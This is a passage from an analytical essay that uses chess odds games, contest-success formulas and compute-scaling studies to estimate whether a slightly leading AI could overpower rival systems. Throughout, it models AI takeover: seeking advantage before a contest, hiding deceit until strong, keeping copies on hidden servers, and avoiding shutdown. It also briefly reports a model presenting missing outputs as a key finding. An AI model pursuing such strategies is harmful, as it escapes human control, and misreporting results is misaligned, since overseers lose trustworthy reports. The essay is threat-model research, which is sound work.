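Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, already wrote that a game ought to end in a draw if both sides play properly. At the time this was mostly theory. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) points out that 75% of the games in Steinitz's title match of 1886 had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, and puts the difference down to modern players making far fewer mistakes. Winning requires a mistake by the other side. As mistakes become rarer, extra skill has less and less to exploit, until a better player and a slightly worse one get the same results. (Jones's Hex programs likewise stopped gaining once they played perfectly.)

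People who expect a small lead to be decisive have a good reply, which is that more complicated games take more skill to draw. Anyone can learn to draw at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, but in chess draws become the usual result only at a much higher level of skill. The real world is far more complicated than either game, and people running companies or fighting wars may be like a small child playing a third game of chess. AI systems could be far better than people and still make plenty of mistakes that a slightly better system could exploit.

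This is probably correct about the distance to perfect play. Go has fixed rules, a board of 361 points and no hidden information, yet programs still have room to improve after ten years of superhuman play. It would therefore be surprising if AI systems soon ran out of room to improve at science, persuasion or military planning.

A small lead may not be enough to win, because the defender doesn't have to be perfect. To avoid losing, a chess player only has to stay within the drawing margin. Two sides could both be far from the best possible play and still be unable to defeat each other if defending is easy enough. The size of the margin will differ from one kind of conflict to another. Buterin, who hopes for air filters and virus sensors, is in effect claiming that it can be made wide in biology. Bengio assumes that it is narrow in his example of a pathogen released without warning. The complexity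 of the world doesn't show which of them is right.

Unpredictability also limits what skill can do. A much better forecaster will beat a worse one at predicting the weather two days ahead, but will have little edge at predicting it for a particular day next year. A plan to take over the world has to work in one attempt, and it may depend on how millions of people react over months or years. In the parts of a conflict that nobody can predict, a small lead would help only on average, over many attempts. It may be more useful in fast, well-understood contests, such as finding a flaw in a known piece of software.

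Real conflicts also start from unbalanced positions, since one side may have more computer chips, more money or several months' head start. The TCEC finals suggest that a lead helps most when such differences have already brought a conflict close to the line between a draw and a win. If the coalition's resources give it a clearly better position, a slightly more capable leader may do no better than a draw. Handicap games directly measure how far skill can make up for missing pieces or stones.

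### Which side a stalemate favors

If the leader wants lasting control, a stalemate favors the coalition. When the contest starts level and draws are as common as in engine games, five rivals resisting a takeover wouldn't need to match the leader or even cooperate very well, as long as each avoided a losing mistake. If the leader only has to avoid being shut down, a stalemate favors the leader, and an 18-point lead would add little to a defense that would probably have held anyway.

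Accidents also matter more in a deadlock. A clerical error helped to decide one correspondence chess championship, and a death decided the next. Two of the 91 wins in TCEC's 2026 Premier Division came from engine crashes. Among evenly matched AI systems, a power failure or a careless employee could matter more than the difference in ability.

A leader that understood this would have good reason to seek an advantage before the contest began. TCEC's organizers raised the number of decisive games in a final from almost none to 64 by starting the engines from positions that favored one side. A leading AI system could try to gain a similar advantage by gathering computing power or by attacking before its rivals were ready. The rivals would then have to stop it from gaining that advantage, and they might have to act before it had done anything that looked like an attack.

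## How large a material handicap can a stronger player overcome?

Chess players of very different strength can have a fair game if the stronger one starts with fewer pieces, which is called *giving odds*. A player who gives queen odds, for example, starts without a queen. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a player's full set of pieces is worth 39. If a handicap leads to an even score, it shows how much material the stronger player's extra skill can replace, which gives a rough exchange rate between skill and resources.

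### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find the handicap at which an ordinary player can beat Stockfish. Titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, so the Elo formula gives the human one chance in 1.3 million of winning without a handicap.

The human won about 90% of the games when Stockfish was missing its queen, about 50% when it was missing two bishops, and about 2% when it was missing a rook. The samples were small: ten games at queen odds, apparently four with two bishops missing, and roughly 50 at rook odds.

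The human won by avoiding terrible mistakes and trading pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. After both sides trade off all their knights and bishops, the human has 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

By the usual count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, so the difference between 2% and 50% looks odd. The blogger attributes it to the rook sitting in the corner for much of the game, which effectively leaves the human without an advantage in the opening. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on handicap engines, argues in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* that the usual values hold only for endgames. He values a knight at about 3 pawns at the start of the game, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, which makes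 two bishops worth about 3 pawns more than a rook.

The experiment was a response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and compares humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replies that an amateur can beat a grandmaster if given an extra queen. Some imbalances of resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, so a less intelligent AI that people can control might defeat a much more intelligent one that they can't.

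### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish isn't built for odds games, which is a problem for this experiment. It chooses the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so this criterion does little to favor a trap that most people would fall into. A human master in the same position would complicate the game as much as possible and wait for a mistake.

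*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference using rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can gain an edge over a player who chooses at random, but that player also gains no edge over an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper beats this opponent, at the risk that they notice and switch to scissors. The handicap versions of Leela Chess Zero take this kind of risk when they retreat pieces to bad squares to avoid trades and steer for pawn structures in which people have little experience.

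Even the early versions were much harder to beat than Stockfish. They used ordinary networks with a setting called *contempt*, which makes the engine assume its opponent is weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts the queen-odds version at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale. The blogger who won 90% of games against Stockfish with the same handicap was rated 1600 on that scale, so Leela would have scored about 76% against them.

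These ordinary networks had learned from games with full armies. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), they played much worse as more pieces were removed, and sometimes evaluated positions as if a missing bishop were still there. Volunteers then trained networks specifically for handicap games. Kaufman and the developer Kolby McGowan describe the method in Kaufman's forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A strong network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games against networks that imitate human play, starting each game with pieces missing and always playing the same color. The new network learns from these games how to play that color with a handicap and how people tend to play the other.

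The engine's search also had to change. An engine normally spends more and more of its search on the opponent's best replies, so if it searches long enough, it finds the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them. Joshi (2025) tested this in *Search-contempt* at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Leela won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions per move, but 25% when it examined 20,000.

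Joshi's solution is to stop improving the opponent's replies early. After a few visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply, and it keeps sampling replies in those proportions however bad they turn out to be. The imagined opponent stays fallible while Leela's own moves keep improving. With this change, Leela won 58% of games when searching 800 positions and 82% when searching 20,000. Treating these percentages as expected scores, the improvement from 35% (the best result with ordinary search) to 82% is worth about 365 rating points. Against people online, where the bots search less deeply, the gain was around 150 points.

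### Results against masters and grandmasters

In 2024, the first specialized network played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14, drew two and lost two. The best earlier engine at this handicap and speed, Komodo Dragon, had won three games against grandmasters, drawn eight and lost ten (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

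| Handicap | Time for each player | Leela's opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | Aleksandr Lenderman | 18 | 83% |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Hikaru Nakamura | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 31 | 71% |
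| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Felix Xie | 57 | 56% |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 41% |

Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, did better than other top players. Kaufman, posting as lkaufman, reports that players in the world's top 50 had previously scored 4% in 80 games at knight odds. Nakamura later tried rook odds and still lost, 9.5 to 4.5. He was surprised that the larger handicap didn't help more (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

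Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the public challenge in March 2026 that produced the last two rows of the table. Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. The first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. Several grandmasters and at least nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried. At three minutes per game with no extra time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organizers then allowed one additional second per move. Xiong had a losing first day but eventually won 20–14. Xie came closest among the others with 25–32, and nobody else scored much above 30%.

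The participants also said that draws were fairly easy to get, because Leela usually allowed players to repeat moves when it was still far behind. A draw did little for players trying to win the prize, but it might be enough for a coalition resisting a takeover. These scores therefore probably overstate how well a leader with fewer resources would do at gaining lasting control.

The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test, with slow games, prize money and precautions against cheating. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. The Leela Chess Zero project checked the humans' moves with Stockfish and found that nobody had won with an accuracy below 97%, and that some had lost with 90 to 92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually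 until one serious error by the human made the game close, then won as the human made further small errors.

By December 2025, the handicap bots had played over a million public games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* breaks down some of these games by handicap, speed and player rating, and warns that the results probably overstate Leela's strength. People who keep winning get bored and stop or choose a harder setting, while people who keep losing try again. Many players also play as fast as Leela when they don't need to, and one commenter said they resigned early because the games were unrated. The post's guess is that all this inflates Leela's rating by a couple of hundred points.

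Titotal was right that some handicaps are too large to overcome. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela in about 40 minutes of trying when it started without its knights and bishops. But the limit is much higher than the experiment suggested. A player rated 1100 is very unlikely to beat the present queen-odds bot at blitz. Kaufman thinks a human needs to be close to international master strength just to break even against it at that speed.

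### Thinking time and the price of a piece

Leela plays quickly at every time limit, so a longer game mostly helps the human. At rook odds in blitz, Leela performed like a 2909-rated player against the world's top 50. In the slow games in Jerusalem, it performed like a 2321-rated player. In a 60-move game, the blitz players had about five minutes each and the Jerusalem players had two hours, 24 times as much. If the whole 588-point difference came from thinking time, each doubling of that time would be worth almost 130 points. This is probably too high, because many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers or young adults whose ratings lagged behind their ability.

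The chess programmer Christopher Whittington doubted that fast games show anything, because it is far too easy to overlook something obvious in blitz. He asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour per player (Whittington 2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*). Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would drop by several hundred points at slow speeds. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin's results against Leela provide some evidence of this. He was leading a slow match at knight odds by 4–3 with one game left, according to Kaufman (quoted in Blass 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

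The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in slow games, a player rated about 2600 would score 50% against its engine if the engine started without a knight, and a player rated 2400 would do so if it started without a rook. With two knights missing, the figure is perhaps 2000, so removing the second knight lowers the rating a player needs to score 50% by about 600 points.

A piece is worth less in the hands of a weaker player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of the rating lead needed to make up for a missing knight:

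| Weaker player | Lead that offsets a knight (points) |
|---|---|
| Around international master level | About 1,000 |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old player | About 50 |

Children playing chess leave pieces where their opponent can take them for nothing, so one missing knight makes little difference to who wins. A master keeps the extra knight and eventually wins with it. This is why one blogger's father, a strong club player, could start without his queen against a child and still win most of the time.

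Hintze's *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* found that missing pieces lowered the ratings of shallow-searching versions of Stockfish more than those of deep-searching ones, perhaps because the deep versions were better at saving draws. Hintze had Stockfish play against itself at 20 search depths and with 21 sets of missing pieces, making 420 versions. The result is some reason to doubt Kaufman's rule for engines, but the method was shaky. The raw ratings ran from about −2500 to 5000, and Hintze had to use a fitted curve to convert them to a realistic scale. Even the shallowest version was rated about 1600 with all its pieces, so the experiment doesn't show how much a missing piece lowers a beginner's rating.

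### Rivals who make few mistakes

A coalition of rival AI systems would resemble Kaufman's masters far more than the children. Leela's tricks work because people eventually miss something, and one poster in Whittington's thread argues that at queen-for-knight odds Leela can't even draw unless the human blunders. Rivals at 90% of the leader's strength would presumably miss few of the leader's traps.

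The difference shows up in two formulas for turning an advantage into a chance of winning. Lichess uses one for human players, which *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes. For an advantage of c hundredths of a pawn, it is equivalent to

winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

This gives 59% for a one-pawn advantage and 75% for three pawns. For two equally strong copies of Stockfish, the documentation of Stockfish puts a one-pawn advantage at a 50% chance of winning. Nearly all the other games are draws, so the expected score is about 75%. By this measure, one pawn is worth as much between strong engines as three pawns are between people. (The scales don't match exactly, because engines have redefined their "pawn" over the years.)

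The TCEC finals provide similar evidence. Their unbalanced openings amount to a handicap of about one pawn. With a 63-point lead over Reckless, Stockfish sometimes drew from the worse side but apparently never won from it.

The leader's 18-point lead in the running example would offset very little material. Near master level, it takes 1,000 points to offset a knight. If the rate is the same for small handicaps, 18 points offset about a twentieth of a pawn, or less than a seven-hundredth of a full army. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the leader could give up only half a pawn.

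If each rival has 90% of the leader's resources as well as 90% of its skill, the coalition has 4.5 times as much material as the leader. If the coalition has a normal army of 39 points, the leader has 8.7, which is roughly a king and eight pawns. Leela is so far above people that nobody can measure its lead properly, yet at queen-for-knight odds a top grandmaster could beat it with only 20% more material (36 points against 30). Small shortages matter unusually much in chess, because a player who is a piece ahead can trade down until nothing else is left. The ratio may therefore be different elsewhere, and force ratios in war are a better guide to that. But on chess evidence alone, a slightly better leader has no chance against a united coalition with 4.5 times its resources.

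Skill at odds games involves more than fooling humans. In the discussion of Nakamura's matches, Kaufman argues that a side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In testing, the odds bots were far better than normal engines at giving odds to programs that imitate people. Kaufman expects this advantage to be smaller against traditional engines, "but still clearly true". A leader that has trained for conflict with fewer resources might therefore do better than its general ability suggests.

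This training depends on having a good model of the opponent. Leela's networks practiced hundreds of thousands of times against imitations of human players, who make familiar kinds of mistakes. As with the attacks on KataGo, a leader could practice much more easily against a copy of its rival than against a private system that keeps changing. A failed trap also usually leaves the player who set it worse off. The rivals can practice too. A Lichess player with a blitz rating of about 2470 needed about 70 games to score above 50% against the queen-odds bot, and Xiong credited the win in March to earlier games against the bot.

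### Secrecy, invention and persuasion

As titotal notes, chess leaves out several things that might favor the smarter side, including secret information, a much larger choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal. A chess player can't invent a new piece during the game or persuade an opponent's piece to change sides. An AI system that can do the equivalent could start with very little and acquire resources from its opponents during the conflict, so the 4.5-to-1 disadvantage would apply only at the start.

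This is a serious objection to the idea that people could easily defeat a far more intelligent AI because people start with almost all the resources. It gives less reason to expect a leader to win when its rivals are nearly as capable, since they can also invent and persuade, and can explain to people how the leader is trying to manipulate them. If invention depends partly on luck, five rivals also have five chances to make the decisive discovery. A small lead in skill can matter more in the real world than in chess and still not make up for a large shortage of resources.

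The objection about secrecy is harder to dismiss. One commenter on the blogger's post disputes the assumption that people would catch a dangerous AI early, because detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. A malevolent system wouldn't reveal itself when it was weakest. In an odds game, both players know that the game has started, and the player with the extra queen uses it from the first move. Rivals' extra computing power and money help them much less if they don't know about the threat, or if they learn of it only after the leader has disabled some of what they own.

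The same uncertainty can hurt the leader, which may not know what its rivals have noticed or what defenses they have prepared in secret. Leela can lose hundreds of thousands of practice games and keep playing, whereas a leader whose first attempt fails may lose its access to computers before it can try again. While the leader still depends on people for electricity and data centers, they may not need to outthink it, since they could, in titotal's example, fire a missile at its servers.

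## How much does extra intelligence or computing power raise the chance of winning?

Handicap games show how much skill it takes to replace a missing knight, but chess players can't buy skill by the unit. AI developers partly can, by spending more on computing power. Economists have a standard formula for contests in which each side's chance depends on how much it puts in. If one side commits x and the other commits y, the first side wins with probability

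P = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed this formula in 1980 for *rent-seeking*, spending money to capture wealth instead of creating it, as companies do when they lobby for a monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the same reasoning applies to wars, elections, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. P can also stand for a share of the prize.

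The exponent m, called the *decisiveness exponent*, sets how steeply the odds of winning rise with the ratio of resources. A side with twice its opponent's resources has odds of 2^m to 1, which is 2 to 1 if m is 1 and 8 to 1 if m is 3. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the side with more resources always wins, even if it is only one soldier ahead. With m = 1 and strengths in place of resources, the formula is the same as Elo's. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the derivations of such formulas into four types and show that this formula has a derivation of each type.

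In the running example, suppose the leader has 100 units of resources and each of its five rivals has 90. Tullock's formula for more than two players has a term for each player in the denominator. The table shows the leader's chance of winning against one rival, in a free-for-all among all six, and against a coalition of the five rivals with 450 units combined.

| Decisiveness exponent m | Against one rival | Free-for-all | Against a united coalition |
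|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| 1 | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| 1.25 | 53% | 19% | 13% |
| 3 | 58% | 22% | 1% |
| 10 | 74% | 36% | under 0.001% |
| 21 | 90% | 65% | under 0.001% |

For the leader to beat a single rival nine times out of ten, m has to be about 21. Anyone who expects a 10% lead to be decisive is therefore claiming either that returns are extremely steep or that the leader's advantage is really much larger than 10%. Steep returns also favor whichever side is bigger, so they hurt the leader badly if the rivals can pool their resources. At m = 10, the leader wins three-quarters of its duels but has essentially no chance against the united coalition.

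If m is below 1, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the rivals do better as five separate contestants than as one large one. All of this assumes that the rivals' contributions simply add up, which is more plausible for money or chips than for intelligence.

### Ratios and differences

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides, so 100 against 90 gives the same odds as 1,000 against 900. Hirshleifer compares it with an alternative that depends on the difference:

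P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))).

Here k replaces m. With k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plots, a side with 100 units beats a side with 90 about 60% of the time. If both sides grow tenfold, the stronger side wins 98% of the time, although the weaker side still has 90% as much.

Elo's formula takes the difference form when applied to ratings and the ratio form when applied to strengths, so choosing between the two forms means choosing a scale. This choice matters a great deal for AI because computing power has been growing fast. If results depended on the absolute difference in computing power, a constant percentage lead would become decisive just because everybody had more.

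Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits a clash under nearly ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while the difference form suits conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and victors are exhausted. A side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio form if its opponent commits anything, but under the difference form with k = 0.04 it keeps about a 2% chance of winning (or share of the prize) against 100 units. A leader with copies hidden on unknown servers would have such a refuge, which helps if it only has to survive.

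Motivation can matter as much as resources. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, again with the difference form, two sides are equally good at fighting, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The keener side does best by spending about 66, the other side does best by spending nothing in response, and the keener side gets 93% of the prize. A system that wanted control much more than its rivals wanted to stop it could therefore do very well with no lead in ability.

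### Computing power in Hex

Jones measured how steeply results improve with computing power in one game, Hex. Using AlphaZero, a method of learning games through self-play, Jones trained neural networks of different sizes for different lengths of time. Roughly 200 training runs produced about 2,800 saved versions, and Jones calculated their ratings from some 700 million games they played against each other.

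Jones looked at the best rating any version reached for each amount of training compute. With very little compute, the programs played at random. The best rating then climbed by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play.

The decisiveness exponent m follows from the slope of the climbing part, where rating = 500 × log10(compute) plus a constant. Strength is 10^(rating/400), so it is proportional to compute^(500/400), which makes m = 1.25. A program with twice its opponent's training compute then leads by 150 points and wins 70% of games. Jones rounds this to about two wins in three, which would strictly require m = 1. A rival with 90% of the leader's compute would be 23 points behind and win 47% of games.

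Jones fitted the same slope to every board size, and it described all of them well. Board size mainly changed how much more compute it took to go from random to perfect play. On the fitted curves, tripling the compute is enough on the 3 × 3 board, while the 9 × 9 board requires multiplying it by about 4,400. In Hex, then, greater complexity didn't make a given ratio of compute any more decisive, although people who expect a small lead to be decisive point to the complexity of the real world.

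A trailing program could also make up the difference by searching more during play. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. At that rate, a rival with 90% of the leader's training compute would catch up by searching 13% more. Rivals with spare computing power could cancel a small training lead fairly easily, as long as the contest allowed time for the extra search.

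Jones had also wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have indicated that the programs had discovered a key insight, but it improved smoothly. A jump would matter because a leader just past it could be far ahead of rivals just short of it. But Hex has very simple rules, and Jones notes that the smoothness may be peculiar to it.

### The highest number wins

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed Jones to a toy model that gives nearly the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If the leader draws 100 numbers and a rival draws 90, each of the 190 is equally likely to be the highest, so the leader wins with probability 100/190, or about 53%. A player with x units of compute beats one with y units with probability x/(x + y), which is the contest formula with m = 1.

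The numbers might represent strategies. Each side searches through as many ideas as its computing power allows, and the side that finds the best one wins. Jones suggests that Hex might reduce to something like this but treats the match as a coincidence until similar results turn up elsewhere. The fitted slope for Hex is also somewhat steeper than the toy model's. The model is still useful because it shows how a leader can have more ideas than a rival and yet often lose to a single better one. If several rivals could pool their draws, the group's total would be the sum of each member's draws.

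Counting only who has the highest number leaves out draws. Suppose the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a player must be at least 0.01 ahead to win outright. With 100 numbers against 90, the leader wins about 21% of the time, the rival wins 17%, and the rest are draws. These figures are similar to those for an 18-point lead in elite human chess. If both sides have ten times as many numbers, their best numbers are nearly always within 0.01 of each other because both are close to the maximum of 1. The leader then wins outright less than once in 10,000 contests.

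If everyone's computing power grows tenfold and the leader keeps the same percentage lead, its chance of winning rises toward certainty in Hirshleifer's difference form, stays the same in the ratio form, and almost disappears in this version of the toy model. The toy model's result depends on there being a best possible number. If a few ideas are enormously better than the rest and a better one is always possible, clear wins stay common. Nobody knows which case fits weapons research or political strategy.

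### Flatter returns in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they rotate one quarter of the board after each move. Neumann and Gros trained each kind of program six times from different random starting points, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result, and compared over 2,000 versions.

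Ratings again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until play was nearly perfect, but the line was much flatter. The exponent was only 0.55, which means that a tenfold increase in compute added 220 rating points. The exponent for the size of the neural network, given as much training as it could use, was about 0.88. Each exponent was nearly the same in both games.

| What one side has more of | m | Expected score with twice as much | Leader's score against a rival with 90% as much | Ratio needed to score 90% |
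|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute in Hex | 1.25 | 70% | 53% | 6 to 1 |
| Random numbers in the toy model | 1 | 67% | 53% | 9 to 1 |
| Network size in Connect Four and Pentago | 0.88 | 65% | 52% | 12 to 1 |
| Training compute in Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 51% | 54 to 1 |

Neumann and Gros don't know why extra compute raised the chance of winning so much more in Hex. The cause may be a difference between the games or the design of the networks, since Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed. Either way, these exponents are far below the 21 that a leader with a 10% advantage would need to beat a single rival nine times in ten.

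They also apply only when developers use their compute well. Each amount of compute has a best network size, and developers who choose the wrong size get a weaker player from the same compute. A rival with 90% of the leader's compute and a better training method could easily be the stronger player.

Extra resources can even make a program play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained programs to play checkers and Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a board and capture them. Ratings rose with network size up to a point, then fell. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the programs had not already reached perfect play.

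The likely cause is that checkers and Oware games often reach the same small set of endings, while most Connect Four games finish in different positions. Late positions in checkers and Oware therefore appear unusually often in the training data. The largest networks got better at judging these common positions and worse at judging the early ones that matter more for winning. An AI company that outspent its rivals might make the same mistake if it trained its system on many common situations but few decisive ones.

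### From general ability to one task

A leader's advantage in general ability may be larger or smaller in the particular contest it has to win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the connection as a sloping line between two plateaus. Let g be a system's general ability in rating points. Its rating at a given task is

- constant while g is below a threshold g₁, because the system can't do the task at all
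- higher by α points for each extra point of g between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- constant again above g₂, where saturation sets in.

A toddler who loses every game of chess is an example of the lower plateau. When language models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, their results roughly followed the predicted shape.

The slope α is a decisiveness exponent. If one system's general strength is s times another's, the ratio between their strengths at the task is s^α. The exponent linking compute to general strength can be multiplied by α to find how strength at the task rises with compute. For example, if general strength rose in proportion to compute^1.25, as strength at Hex did, and α were 2 for hacking, strength at hacking would rise in proportion to compute^2.5.

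If α is 2, the leader's 18-point general lead becomes a 36-point lead at the task, which gives an expected score of 55% against one rival. If α is 0.5, the expected score is 51%. If both systems are on the same plateau, the expected score is 50%, however intelligent they are.

Engels and colleagues use a straight line as a simplification, so a lead of 18 general points can't become more than 18α points at the task, even when the leader has just passed the first threshold and the rival hasn't. If ability at some task jumped, for example because one idea made a new kind of weapon possible, a tiny general lead could give a decisive advantage. Modelling such a breakthrough would require a curve with a step in it. Jones found no such step in Hex, but inventing a weapon is a very different task.

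### Intelligence and power

Nobody has measured m for a struggle over political or military power. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that power comes more from authority and cooperation than from individual intelligence, which is one reason to think m is low for intelligence. A president can send an army to war because officers, tax officials and judges go along with it, but a citizen who holds no office couldn't do so through intelligence alone, however clever they were.

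The contest formula can put a number on the disagreement. Suppose a side's strength is its resources multiplied by its intelligence to some power a, where resources include the people who obey it. The coalition of five has 4.5 times the leader's resources, and the leader is 1.11 times as intelligent as each of them. To break even, the leader needs 1.11^a = 4.5, which makes a about 14. An 11% advantage in intelligence would have to be worth as much as having four and a half times the money, machines and followers. (This treats the coalition as no smarter than one of its members, which is generous to the leader.)

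Evidence about people partly supports Patel's view. For decades, nearly all young Swedish men took an ability test for military service, so researchers can compare their scores with their later careers. The economists Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that the typical head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but hardly any of the men who scored that high ran a large company. The sociologist Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues found in 2023 that scores rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then leveled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

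But the test had only nine grades, so it couldn't separate very able people from exceptional ones. In technical work, the benefits of greater intelligence seem to continue at higher levels. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children for decades, found that even within the top 1%, those with the best scores at about 13 later earned more doctorates and patents. Extra intelligence may well help more with finding software flaws than with getting people to do what one says. If so, a capability lead would be more useful to an AI system trying to steal a competitor's model than to one trying to run a country.

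The case for steep returns usually starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, and on this view that modest difference gave humans overwhelmingly more power. There are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what people decide to do.

Patel's supporters can answer that people took over the planet through language, trade and accumulated knowledge, mostly long after their brains had reached their present size. A lone human in a forest poses little threat to a troop of chimpanzees. But intelligence made this cooperation possible, so both explanations can be true. An AI system may also acquire authority in a way that a clever citizen can't, because companies and governments have good reasons to hand more decisions to whichever system makes them best. It can also run many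 copies that work together without the rivalries of a human organization.

These are good reasons to think that a system far above everyone else could become very powerful, but they are much weaker in the running example. A system at 90% of the leader's strength can also talk, invent, run copies of itself and accept authority, so its position is nothing like that of a chimpanzee facing a human. Its owners may also prefer it simply because they control it.

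### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Current AI systems provide some evidence that a lead in general ability does not always carry over to a particular kind of work. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

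Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. Its researchers grade the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%.

In November 2026, Epoch repeated the test with their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. The two were roughly tied on the index, but on real work Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 65%, so Fable 5.2 missed about half as many of the things Epoch was looking for. Systems that look equal on a broad measure of ability can therefore differ a good deal in what they produce, which makes it hard to know which one leads and by how much.

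They were still tied in pass-or-fail terms, though. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This resembles a chess game that ends in a draw even though one side played better. Once the best models are close to a pass mark, however, a small improvement can produce a large difference in results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of freelance projects in which an AI's work was at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, reached 15.8%, nearly twice the 8.3% of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though both fell short on most projects.

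High benchmark scores seem to carry over least to work that requires judgment. In the October tests, models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, had already warned that even tests based on real jobs tend to use neat, self-contained tasks, so a high score wouldn't mean a model could do the whole job. A campaign for power would be much messier than any of these tasks, and it would face opponents, which none of these tests include.

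Epoch's ranking doesn't settle which of the two models is better, either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite the model being bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. If price decides how many copies each side can run, a cheaper system that is slightly worse per copy could still do more work in total. A coalition whose members are strong in different fields may also include a system that is better than the leader at the task the leader depends on to win.

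## Can many weaker players beat a stronger one by combining their decisions?

*Pooling* means combining several agents' ideas or votes into one decision. In theory, it can make a group of a few slightly weaker systems much stronger than the leading system. How well it works in practice depends a lot on whether the members make different mistakes and whether they can tell a good proposal from a bad one. A coalition may lose even when one member has a better plan than the leading system's, because the other members vote for a worse one.

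### Perfect pooling

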